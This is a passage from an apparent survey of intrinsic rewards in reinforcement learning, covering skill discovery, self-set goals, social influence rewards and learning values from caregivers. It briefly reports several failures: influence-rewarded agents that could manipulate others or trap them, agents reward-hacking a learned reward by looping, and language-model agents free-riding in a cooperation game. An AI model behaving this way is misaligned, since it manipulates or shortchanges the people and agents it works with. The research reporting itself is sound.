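1. A network φ places each observation on a map with only a few dimensions. States one step apart in the world can be at most 1 apart on the map.
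2. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a random direction z on the map.
3. The agent receives r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, which is how far the step took it in that direction.
4. The agent trains φ to make these rewards as large as possible within the limit on distances.

The rewards over an episode add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. Raising an arm and then lowering it therefore earns nothing, while moving steadily in the chosen direction for 100 steps can earn up to 100. Because the map has so few dimensions, training uses them to represent changes that take a long time to complete. For a walking robot, they represent its location on the floor rather than the angles of its legs.

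Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in various directions from camera images alone. Curiosity methods, including ICM, RND and Plan2Explore, failed to explore the full space even with a simpler simulated ant, whose position and joint angles they received directly. A body with many joints can take so many poses that an agent can keep finding new ones while staying in the same place.

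The map gives the same distance in both directions, so it has to use the shorter of the two. This is a flaw because a robot in a kitchen can drop a plate in a moment but can never make it whole again, and the map still has to put the whole plate and the broken one close together. Park and colleagues say this mattered little in their tests, where the robots could reverse most of their movements, and suggest a measure that depends on direction. METRA also assumes that the world's rules stay fixed, which is unlikely over a robot's lifetime. People chose the number of dimensions or skills separately for each robot, and coloured the floors so that the walking robots could work out their location from the images.

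### One reward after another

DIAYN and METRA fix the number of skills, or of dimensions, before training starts. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, instead add skills one at a time, each with its own reward function in the form of a neural network. To create the next skill, the method repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs its latest skill and records the states it visits.
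2. It then acts at random for a fixed number of steps and records the states it reaches this way.
3. It trains the reward network to give high values to the states from step 2 and low values to those from step 1, as well as to the states recorded in step 1 for every earlier skill.
4. It trains a new policy on this reward, reusing much of what the previous policy learned.

Each reward therefore favours places just beyond what the agent can already do. Meier and Mujika tested this in a maze of 32 by 32 cells, where a wrong move in a danger zone sent the agent back to the start. They calculated that an agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes to reach the far corner. Their agent reached it after learning roughly 40 skills.

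The later rewards were too hard to learn from scratch. Meier and Mujika tested three ways of reusing the previous policy, such as letting it act for the first part of each episode. Agents that used all three learned every reward in the sequence, but agents missing any one of them stopped progressing after about 19 to 29 rewards.

The same method taught a simulated cheetah to do front flips and a humanoid to run on one leg. In Montezuma's Revenge, it learned to collect the first key and visit several rooms, and was limited mainly by the computation needed to train each new skill. An agent that ran for years would also have to store more and more states, because the method keeps those from every earlier skill. The method also can't judge which skills are worth having, so an agent that had learned to carry plates in a kitchen might next learn to drop them.

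### Choosing what counts as different

Each of these methods has its own idea of a new skill. DIAYN looks for states that a classifier can identify, METRA for states that take many steps to reach, and Meier and Mujika's method for states just out of reach. Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, lets the user decide. The user writes a function that rates how similar two skills are, from 0 to 1 in the simplest case, and the agent receives a reward based on the *Vendi Score*, a measure with roots in ecology:

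V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between skills, divided by the number of skills. They show how many independent patterns the table contains. Eight identical skills score 1, eight completely different ones score 8, and two skills with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. In Lintunen's example, eight untrained skills scored 2.6, and eight trained with a method based on mutual information scored 7.6.

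Different similarity functions led to different skills in a simple two-dimensional world. With one function, the skills took the agent in different directions. With another, some skills kept the agent in a small area while others had it roam widely. Lintunen did not test whether any of these skills helped with a later task. VendiRL still relies on the designer's judgement about what makes behaviour worth learning, but it puts that judgement in one place where people can see and change it.

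### What an agent learns to ignore

Learning to control the world also affects what an agent notices. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that maximise the mutual information between their skills and future states, a form of empowerment. It divides the features of a world into three kinds. In a kitchen, for example, a robot can control where the cups are. It can't control whether the family has locked a cupboard, but the lock affects what it can do. It can't control the clouds outside either, and they aren't relevant to it.

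Bastankhah and colleagues prove that such an agent loses nothing by ignoring the clouds. Seeing them gives no evidence about which skill the robot is using, and reacting to them doesn't let it reach a wider range of outcomes. The proof doesn't rule out equally good skills that do react to clouds, so they also assume that the agent uses the simplest skills available.

In experiments by Bastankhah and colleagues, agents ignored noise even without any pressure to be simple. The team added random signals to the observations of two simulated robots and a moving point in a maze, then trained skills with METRA. In all three cases, the agent's internal representation varied at least about a thousand times more with the relevant features than with the noise. Agents that later learned a task from these representations did much better than agents that used the noisy observations directly. By contrast,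 a method that learned to infer actions from existing recordings kept some of the noise if the agent in the recordings had reacted to it.

The noise in these tests didn't depend on the agent's actions, unlike the images on a television that the agent can change with a remote control. The proofs also assume that the agent can observe everything relevant, which a robot can't do in a kitchen with closed cupboards. In some worlds, the representations also leave out features that matter for control.

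(Bastankhah and colleagues treat METRA as a mutual-information method. They cite a later analysis that found the two objectives equivalent, despite the contrast that Park and colleagues drew.)

### Goals as rewards

An agent that has learned a set of skills still has to decide when to use each one. One solution is to split the agent into two controllers, as Kulkarni and colleagues did in 2016 with h-DQN. It is a hierarchical version of the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier agent that learned to play many Atari games. The upper controller picks a goal, such as reaching a ladder. The lower controller learns which moves reach that goal, and receives an intrinsic reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The upper controller's reward is the game's points, so it learns to pick goals that lead to a higher score.

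DQN scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge because it almost never reached the first points by chance. The h-DQN agent learned to fetch the key in the first room and take it to a door, for about 400 points. At first, it picked goals at random to give the lower controller practice, and then it trained the controller and the part that picks goals together.

However, the agent did not invent these goals. Kulkarni and colleagues built a detector that located objects on the screen, such as doors, ladders and the key, and the agent chose among them. They also defined success as reaching an object. This removes much of the game's difficulty, because the agent doesn't have to discover that keys and doors are worth reaching. Meier and Mujika's agent got the key without such a detector.

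An agent can also avoid hand-picked goals by learning skills and how to use them at the same time. The Wayfarer system in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) discovers its own skills, called options, while it plays for points. Its existing options affect what it experiences next, and that experience shapes the options it learns later. Wayfarer doesn't need the separate practice stage that usually comes before a METRA agent gets a task, but it does need a task reward from the start.

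### Agents that set their own goals

Researchers call an agent *autotelic* if it generates, selects and checks its own goals. Such an agent repeats a cycle:

1. **Generate.** The agent produces possible goals, for example by remembering states it has seen or by combining words into instructions.
2. **Select.** It picks one to practise.
3. **Act.** It tries to reach the goal with a policy that takes the goal as an input, so one network can serve many goals.
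4. **Check.** A success test compares the result with the goal and produces the reward.
5. **Learn.** It updates the policy and its record of what it can do.

Hindsight experience replay lets an agent learn from failed attempts. If a robot tries to put a cup on the top shelf but it ends up on the middle one, the agent can store the attempt as a successful example of putting a cup on the middle shelf. The technique requires a success test that the agent can apply to goals it wasn't pursuing.

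Agents can generate goals in several ways. Lintunen describes one system that gives more weight to states the agent has rarely visited, and another in which one agent proposes tasks for a second agent to solve. With any method, most possible goals are too easy or impossible for the agent at any given time, so it needs a way to choose among them.

Learning progress offers one. Instead of measuring how fast predictions improve, the agent measures how fast its success rate on each goal changes, and practises goals in proportion to that change. For a household robot, the numbers might look like this:

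| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Change | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the tap | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| Stack two cups | 20% | 50% | 30 | 50% |
| Rack a plate | 10% | 20% | 10 | 17% |
| Close a drawer | 90% | 70% | 20 | 33% |
| Fold a fitted sheet | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The robot ignores the tap, which it has mastered, and the sheet, which it can't yet fold. It spends a third of its time on the drawer because it has started to forget how to close the drawer. Counting declines as well as improvements lets the same rule teach new skills and maintain old ones over a long life. In practice, the robot also tries some goals at random, because otherwise it would never detect that it had become ready to learn to fold the sheet.

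These success rates are hard to estimate. Twenty attempts at each of 10,000 goals would take 200,000 attempts, and the figures would be out of date by the end. Designers have therefore often sorted goals into a few groups by hand and tracked each group's progress. A 2019 system by Colas and colleagues, which Lintunen also describes, divided what the agent could sense into modules and favoured those where the agent's success was rising or falling.

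*MAGELLAN* (2025), by Gaven, Carta and colleagues, replaces the groups with predictions. Its agent is a language model that receives goals as sentences and learns to predict its chance of success from the wording of each goal. If the agent gets better at growing carrots, its predicted chance of growing potatoes can rise too, even if it has never tried to grow them. The method estimates learning progress on a goal by comparing the current prediction with one from an older copy of the predictor.

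Gaven and colleagues tested this in a text-based world where the agent could pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals, and where many of the goals were impossible. When the set of goals changed during training, MAGELLAN was the only method tested that let the agent master all the achievable ones. This is good evidence that predicted learning progress can guide practice among many goals. But the designers wrote the goals, and the simulation signalled whether the agent had reached them. The agent chose only the order in which to practise them.

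### How much people still specify

Somebody usually defines the space of possible goals and the test for success in these systems. Together these determine every reward the agent can give itself, even though nobody writes a separate reward for each goal. If the goals are positions of a robot's hand, the agent can practise indefinitely without learning to clean anything. In a simulator, a success test for "the cup is on the shelf" takes one line of code, because the simulator stores the cup's position. A robot in a real kitchen has to infer that position from camera images, so it needs a trained detector or a learned measure of similarity.

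METRA partly removes the need for a hand-written test. Given an image of a goal, the agent locates it on its map and picks the skill that leads in that direction, without further training. In five goal-reaching tasks, this worked better than the earlier methods Park and colleagues compared it with. But an image of a clean table also shows the light from the window and whoever was standing nearby, which the robot can't reproduce. The representations Bastankhah and colleagues studied could help, because they treat two states as the same if the agent reaches them in the same ways.

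An image also shows only one moment, so it can't express a goal such as keeping quiet all evening or clearing the table without breaking anything. Lintunen points out that a goal can be any constraint on behaviour that a reward function can express. This definition covers such cases, but a person or a language model then has to write the function.

Even "reach this state" can mean different things. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, compare three common definitions:

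- The agent earns reward for every moment it spends at the goal, with later moments counting for less.
- The agent earns reward only if it is at the goal at one exact time.
- The agent earns reward for reaching the goal once before a deadline, and possibly more for arriving early.

They prove that these definitions can require different behaviour in the same world. Suppose an agent has to cross a river and can either jump, which is quick but works only 8% of the time, or take a bridge, which is slow but reliable. If the deadline is too short for the bridge, jumping is the only chance of success. If the agent instead earns reward for as long as it stays on the other side, and gives enough weight to future reward, the bridge is better.

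Modirshanechi and colleagues also show that each definition has a matching objective for skill discovery, and that no single objective is best for every definition. A designer who trains an agent's skills before knowing its tasks therefore still has to guess which kind of success will matter for those tasks.

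## Can influence over other agents serve as a reward?

Empowerment measures an agent's control over its surroundings, which in a shared house include people and perhaps other robots. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar measure in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their *social influence reward* is an intrinsic reward for actions that change what other agents do.

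Earlier social rewards either suited a single environment or required agents to see one another's rewards. One penalised agents in a foraging game for eating more than their share, so it applies only in environments with food to share. Jaques and colleagues wanted a reward that an agent could compute from the behaviour it observes, so that agents could learn independently in many environments.

### Cleanup and Harvest

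They tested it on two games from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Both games are *social dilemmas*, in which each agent gains in the short run by being selfish, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. Five agents move around a grid, see only the squares near them, and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. An agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

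Wang and colleagues evolved altruistic preferences in a game called Cleanup. Apples grow more slowly the more waste there is in the river, and each episode starts with too much waste for any to grow. The river is some distance from the apple field, so each agent does better by waiting in the field while the others clean.

In Harvest, apples grow without any cleaning, but only near other apples. At each step, a missing apple grows back with a probability of 0.05 if there are at least three others nearby, 0.005 if there is one, and 0 if there are none. The average wait rises from 20 steps to 200 as the number of nearby apples falls from three to one, and a bare patch never regrows. The group does best if agents leave some apples unpicked, but an agent that leaves an apple can lose it to another agent.

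Cleanup is still difficult for some current AI systems. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested teams of five language-model agents on a version that also required them to learn recipes for tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning over repeated trials, and their rewards held steady or rose. Four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

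### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues addressed these dilemmas by making agents dislike unequal rewards, an idea they took from economics. Agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its reward at this step, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the others. Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older ones count for less. The first penalty is a simple model of envy, and the second of guilt.

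Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With these values, an agent whose recent total is 6 loses 0.2 per step if the other four each have 2. An agent with 2 loses 5 per step if one other agent has 6 and the rest have 2.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two learned to clean consistently, because providing apples for the others was the quickest way to reduce the penalty. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent could stop the others from overharvesting by fining them, although the group lost a lot of reward to fines. The penalties arrived as soon as an agent behaved selfishly, long before the apples ran out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, they stopped helping.

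These agents had to see everyone's rewards at every step. A household robot would need to know how satisfied each family member was at each moment. Guilty agents are also easy to exploit, so guilt works only if most of the group has it.

Training agents to maximise the group's total reward has the same requirement. Jaques and colleagues also tried this, and it raised the total in both games. But in Cleanup, whenever the group's return exceeded 20, at least one agent's own return was zero or negative.

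### How the influence reward works

Under Jaques and colleagues' method, agent A receives

r = w₁e + w₂c,

where e is its task reward, c is its influence, and the designer chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. Influence is a sum over every other agent B:

c = Σ_B KL( p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s) ).

Here a is A's action, b is B's action in response, and s is B's situation, including its memory. The algorithm calculates each term in four steps:

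1. It finds the probability of each of B's possible actions, given what A did.
2. It replaces A's action with others that A could have taken, leaves everything else unchanged, and finds B's probabilities in each case.
3. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the actions that A was more likely to take. The result, p(b | s), describes how B would behave if it didn't know what A had done.
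4. It rewards A with the KL divergence between the probabilities from step 1 and this average.

Suppose A moves or stays with equal probability. B goes up with a probability of 0.9 if A moves and 0.1 if A stays, so on average it goes up half the time. Whichever action A takes, it earns

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

If B ignores A, the probabilities in step 1 equal the average and A receives a reward of 0, even if B behaves completely at random. Empowerment likewise gives no reward for noise alone.

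The average of this reward over A's possible actions is the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

I(a; b | s) = Σₐ p(a | s) × KL( p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s) ).

Jaques and colleagues therefore call influence a social form of empowerment. They reward each action separately instead of using the average, because this makes it easier for A to learn which actions had an effect. For example, if A moved 90% of the time and B responded as before, A would earn only 0.04 bits for moving and 1.79 for staying. B would usually be responding to a move, so A would change B's behaviour much more by staying.

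### Influencing others by acting

The first experiment made two simplifications. The algorithm had direct access to B's policy, which a robot wouldn't have with a person. Influence also went only one way. Some agents acted first and earned the influence reward, while the rest saw those actions and responded. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

Jaques and colleagues compared these groups with a standard learning algorithm, A3C, and with agents that saw one another's actions but received no reward for influence. They tuned each method and ran its best settings with five random seeds. Seeing others' actions helped, but in both games the influence reward eventually led to significantly higher collective reward.

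The Harvest results exclude any run in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had misleadingly high collective rewards because there was one fewer agent to overharvest. As a check, the collective reward was also multiplied by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still scored highest.

In one high-scoring Cleanup group, the influencer learned to communicate through its movements. The other agents wandered about while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer stood still unless it was going to collect an apple. Agents that saw it move could therefore infer that there was an apple outside their own field of view. When it stayed still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared yet. Nobody programmed this signal, which arose because agents have more reason to react to one that moves only for a purpose than to one that is always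 moving.

The influencer was also collecting apples for itself, and every agent in this experiment received the task reward for apples. The result therefore shows that rewarding influence can improve learning from a task reward, but not what agents would do if influence were their only reward.

### Influencing others with messages

In the second experiment, each agent also sent a symbol at every step, which all the others received at the next step. The symbols had no built-in meaning. Each agent had one policy for moving, rewarded only for apples, and another for sending messages, rewarded for influence. The message policy that worked best in Harvest was rewarded for both apples and influence, while the one that worked best in Cleanup was rewarded for influence alone.

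The study came closest here to removing the task reward, but removed it from only half of each agent. The reward for collecting apples still taught the agents how to respond to messages.

For most of training, groups with the influence reward earned significantly more than groups whose message policies were rewarded only for collecting apples. Their symbols also corresponded more consistently to what the sender was doing. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. In those steps, the symbol it sent was closely related to what the listener did next. Agents without the influence reward showed almost no such relationship.

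Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, and found that agents that responded more to messages tended to collect more apples. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and a weak 0.34 in Harvest, where responsiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in reward. Neither correlation proves that listening caused the higher rewards, since an agent that had learned the game well might also have been better at using messages.

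Messages should also help because a listener can ignore them. It trains its movements only to get apples, so it should learn to respond to a message only if doing so brings it more apples. A sender that lied would gradually lose its influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends on agents meeting repeatedly and might fail in one-off encounters. For example, a robot that deals with a different courier every day would have little to lose by misleading them.

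The listener's freedom to ignore messages can also prevent communication from starting. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes a trap in which one agent sends random symbols and the other ignores them. The listener has nothing to learn from the symbols, and the sender gains nothing by making them meaningful. An influence reward doesn't get the agents out of this trap, because every symbol earns 0 if the listener ignores them all.

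Eccles and colleagues instead trained senders to vary their messages with the situation and listeners to react to those messages. In a game where two agents searched for treasure, this made communication appear more consistently, while rewarding senders for influence brought no significant improvement.

### Predicting how others will react

In the third experiment, agents no longer needed access to one another's policies. Each agent trained a *model of other agents*, a network that predicted every agent's next action from all the agents' previous actions and its own view of the game. To estimate its influence, the agent used this network to predict how the others would have acted if it had chosen a different action. All five agents could now influence one another, because the reward measured how one agent's action affected what the others did at the following step.

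Predictions about distant agents were unreliable, so an agent was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see. Groups with this reward collected more apples than groups that learned to predict other agents with the same model but weren't rewarded for influence. Learning to predict others therefore explains only part of the benefit.

The supplement to the paper lists each method's final collective reward:

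| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence by acting | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence with messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than A3C in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The version with a learned model beat it only in Cleanup, and the other two only in Harvest. These results are still impressive, since the influence agents never saw anyone else's rewards. But a designer who wants one reward for many environments would have to choose a version. The weight on influence also needed tuning, and for the version with a learned model, the best weight was about four times as high in Harvest as in Cleanup.

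Nguyen, Le and colleagues, in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, identify another problem with learned models. Agents often neglect to learn about one another because it is difficult and the benefits are not immediate. In the experiments, agents that trained a model of others didn't meet them any more often than agents without one. The researchers therefore added a reward for having other agents in view, which increased when the agent's predictions were poor or its task rewards fell. With this reward, agents met more often, predicted each other better and did better in cooperative tasks. However, an agent that behaved at random would always be hard to predict, so this reward could bring back the noisy-TV problem in a social form.

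### When influence doesn't help anyone

Jaques and colleagues warn that one agent may influence another in uncooperative ways, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on the balance between task reward and influence. Their formula measures how much the influenced agent's behaviour changes, but not whether that agent is better off.

In a simple world used to demonstrate the reward, one agent was trapped in a box and another could either let it out or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. An ordinary agent never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. The agent was rewarded for changing the trapped agent's behaviour, not for helping it, and shutting a free agent in a box could also change its behaviour. A household robot with this reward might hold a door open for someone or stand in the way, depending on which changed the person's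 behaviour more. Influence over people can also become manipulation.

Rewarding influence can also conflict with doing a task well. In the earlier example, suppose the best plan is for A to move at every step. B's average behaviour is then the same as its response to a move, so A earns no influence reward, even though B would react if A stayed. A can earn that reward only by sometimes staying, which makes it worse at the task.

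van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment*, raise this objection and propose rewarding potential influence:

E(A→B) = max I(a; b | s), over all ways in which A could choose its actions.

In the example, this stays at 0.53 bits even if A always moves. The reward encourages agents to stay responsive to each other without requiring them to vary their actions. Adding this reward to the task reward improved performance in three simulated tasks where a speaker had to guide a listener to a landmark. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) describes a similar reward and states that it does not measure whether the reaction is good. The task reward has to distinguish good reactions from bad ones.

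### Later tests

Other researchers have had less success with social influence. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, gave all five agents the version of the influence reward that uses a learned model, and tuned every method they compared. In Cleanup, influence did only marginally better than PPO (a newer learning algorithm) with no intrinsic reward, and about as well as ICM, a curiosity reward not designed for social situations. Agents that could see one another's rewards and gave them varying weight did far better. In Harvest, most methods performed about equally well.

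This tested fast learning, since Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps. In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues took between 20 million and 350 million steps just to raise the weight on influence to its full value, so a longer run might have favoured influence more. Agents that cared about others' rewards also had a weakness, because the best degree of altruism depended on the game and was much higher in Cleanup than in Harvest.

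In the master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) combined curiosity with a form of empowerment in the same two games. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results with PPO, but did not tune the settings.

Influence has also done poorly where task rewards are sparse. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) tested it in a room where two agents had to push a heavy box to a wall. The box moved only if both pushed in the same direction at the same time. Agents with the social influence reward scored 87 on average, compared with 147 for the paper's own method, which also rewards unfamiliar combinations of actions. In a task where both agents had to find their way into a particular room, agents with the social influence reward succeeded 25% of the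 time, compared with 68% for the paper's method.

Researchers often put less effort into tuning a rival method than their own, so these gaps may be exaggerated. But the gaps are plausible, because two agents can influence each other continually without going near the box.

None of these studies repeated the original experiments exactly. Together, they suggest that the benefit of rewarding influence depends heavily on the learning algorithm, the length of training and the task.

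The influence reward also doesn't require an agent to learn anything new. The apple signal could earn the same reward every time, and a robot could earn reward for years by ringing a bell if somebody always came. The other agents might learn to ignore the bell, and the robot would then have to find another way to influence them, but none of these experiments tested whether such adaptation leads to continuing progress.

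### Keeping control in a group

An agent among others can also seek control over its own future instead of their behaviour. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend empowerment to groups by treating the effects of other agents' actions as interference. In the simplest case, where an agent controls one quantity such as its angle, its empowerment is

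E = ½ log₂(1 + S/(N + I)),

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect on that quantity, N is sensor noise and I is interference from others. With S at 15 and N at 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits of empowerment. If other agents add interference of 4, it has only 1 bit.

The interference each agent faces depends on what the others do, so the algorithm has to consider them together:

1. It predicts how small changes in each agent's actions would affect every agent's future.
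2. It finds the pattern of actions that would give one agent the most control, assuming the others keep to theirs.
3. It repeats step 2 for each agent in turn until none can gain control by changing its pattern alone.
4. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its empowerment, or that of another agent it has been assigned to help.

Shah and colleagues used no task reward, which makes their experiments a purer test of intrinsic reward than Cleanup or Harvest. In one simulation, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent could turn only its own. When one agent was much stronger, it swung its pendulum upright and held the weaker one back. When they were about equally strong, both could end up upright. Neither agent had a reward for cooperating or dominating.

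When the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum reached the upright position in many more cases, including some where its agent was too weak to raise it with a self-interested partner. Unlike the influence reward, which increases when the other agent's behaviour changes for better or worse, this altruistic reward increases when the other agent has more control over its own future. For example, a robot that sought to empower a child would have no reason to shut the child in a room.

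The second simulation involved a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Normally they all ended up moving the same way, and each lost most of its control over its own direction. When each maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where every other agent maximised one leader's empowerment, the followers lined up with one another and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

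The algorithm calculated the agents' actions from the exact rules of each simulation, so the agents didn't have to learn any of this. Shah and colleagues also chose which quantity each agent tried to control, how far ahead it looked, and whom the altruists helped. In a family, choosing whom to help would mean deciding whose control over their own life the robot should protect when two people want different things.

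## Can agents learn what to value from people?

Parents praise a child for sharing toys, and many children keep sharing when no adult is watching, but an ordinary reinforcement learner would probably stop once the praise ended. Suppose a household robot values racking a plate at 1 because its owner has always praised it for doing so, and each plate moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward the robot just received. After twenty plates without praise, the estimate falls to about 0.12. Barto noted that learned rewards fade in animals too.

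The owner could switch off the robot's learning before leaving. The robot would keep racking plates but couldn't adapt to a new dishwasher. A robot that learns for a lifetime needs a source of reward when nobody is there to praise it.

### An internal substitute for praise

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a learner *internalises* its caregiver's values by building a model of the caregiver's approval. This *internalised social reward* takes over when the caregiver is absent. In outline, the agent's utility for taking action a in state s is

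U(s, a) = R(s, a) + c · S(s, a) + (1 − c) · Ŝ(s, a),

where R is any reward from the environment itself, S is the caregiver's reward, and Ŝ is the model's prediction of S. The switch c is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. The agent goes through three stages:

1. The caregiver rewards some of the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns from these rewards in the usual way.
2. Over the same period, the agent trains Ŝ to predict which behaviour the caregiver will reward.
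3. The caregiver leaves, and the agent goes on learning with Ŝ as its reward.

The agent must not keep training Ŝ in the third stage. Otherwise, it would treat the missing praise as disapproval, and the internal reward would fade just as the robot's estimate did. So the agent has to distinguish an absent caregiver from one who is present but unimpressed.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested this in small grid worlds with a simulated caregiver. In the main experiment, agents had 6,000 episodes with a caregiver who rewarded them for reaching a goal, then 6,000 without the caregiver. The plain agent learned to reach the goal, but its performance collapsed after the caregiver left, while the agent with the internalised reward kept reaching it.

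In another experiment, the agent learned with the caregiver in a grid with one obstacle and later faced a grid with five. The internalised reward still helped it learn in the harder grid. This is the best argument for internalising a reward instead of just preserving a policy, because the goal is still worth reaching even if new obstacles block the old route.

The same approach worked for teaching an agent to help. The simulated caregiver rewarded the agent for helping another and left after 2,400 episodes. The agent with the internalised reward continued to help. Its permanent reward did not include helping others, although the researchers wrote the caregiver's rule for giving praise.

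The method failed when the agent had too little experience of the caregiver. With a twelfth of the training data, the internal model was inaccurate, and the agent learned to move in loops that collected internal reward without completing the task. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to reward hacking, although here the agent learned the faulty reward itself. Approval was also easy to learn in these grids because it depended on simple events. A parent's approval may depend on whether a child meant to be kind, which is much harder to predict from what the child did.

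### Protecting what the agent has learned

Other rewards can also outweigh an internalised one. If helping earns 3 and the agent's own task later earns 5, an agent that adds up its rewards will stop helping whenever it has to choose. Balogh (2026) addresses this problem in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, whose title refers to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have "maternal instincts" towards people. Balogh argues that a machine first has to learn care as a child does, and has a "mother" network train a "child" network.

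In the simulated world, people ask for water, and the child can serve them or carry on with its own task. The child learns to rate each action from 0 to 1 by its consequences for the other person, including whether it leaves enough time to help later. It may choose only among actions rated at least 0.5, or the highest-rated ones if none reaches that. It then chooses among those actions by its own reward, so a larger reward can't make it acceptable to neglect someone. After the mother leaves, the system accepts an update to the child's internal representation only if the child can still make the required judgements.

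Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and spoke no harmful word in a separate set of 270. But Balogh wrote the definition of harm by hand, and the guarantees apply only to worlds where the designer has described the relevant situations in advance. The water world has 27 such situations, while a kitchen has too many for anyone to list.

### Learning from experts in a shared world

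People also learn from others who aren't trying to teach them. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent could learn this way from experts pursuing their own rewards.

The main test, Goal Cycle, was a grid of 13 by 13 cells with three identical-looking goal tiles. Agents had to visit the tiles repeatedly in a hidden order. They earned 1 for the first tile and for each correct tile after it, and lost 1.5 for each wrong one. Agents turned from red to blue as they collected rewards, which made successful ones easy to recognise. Novices received no reward for copying an expert.

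Ordinary learners got nothing from watching. A standard algorithm updates the policy in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ,

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action the agent took at step t and Gₜ is the return that followed. If the novice earns no reward during an episode, every Gₜ is 0 and so is the update, even if the novice has just watched an expert open a door it could never open itself.

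Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the novice's network to predict what it would see next. Doing this well requires predicting the expert's movements. The prediction error only changes how the network represents the world. It isn't a reward, as it is in curiosity methods, so the agent has no incentive to seek out surprises.

Agents trained alone always stopped after one tile, as did ordinary learners trained beside experts. Most of the agents that learned to predict outperformed the experts, though some failed completely. The successful ones waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed the expert once it had found the correct order. When the experts were imperfect, only one novice in five outperformed them.

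The habit of watching others transferred to new places. With new experts present, these agents did better in a maze, a set of four rooms and a version with four goals than agents trained alone or agents trained to imitate recorded behaviour. But after about 500,000 episodes, an agent that always had experts around depended on them and did worse alone. Changing the mixture to 75% solo and 25% social episodes solved this, and the agent did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

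In a richer world, the same method had no measurable benefit. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, built a multi-agent version of the survival game Craftax with 22 achievements. Agents that couldn't see the expert unlocked 15.4 achievements on average, and so did agents that could see it and learned to predict. The expert itself unlocked only 15.8, so agents had little left to learn from it, and the result doesn't show that social learning fails when an expert is much better than the agents. Agents did benefit from each other's crafting tables. In more than 90% of the cases where an agent used a table, another agent had built it.

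In all these experiments, the experts showed the agents how to earn a reward that the designers had already given them. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, a set of simulations from 2026, comes slightly closer to teaching values. Most learners that had trained beside an expert estimated the worth of different places more accurately than lone learners did, even after the rewards had moved. But "worth" here still means expected reward, so an agent with no reason to want the goal tiles would gain nothing from knowing how they rank.

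### Laughter and other signs of approval

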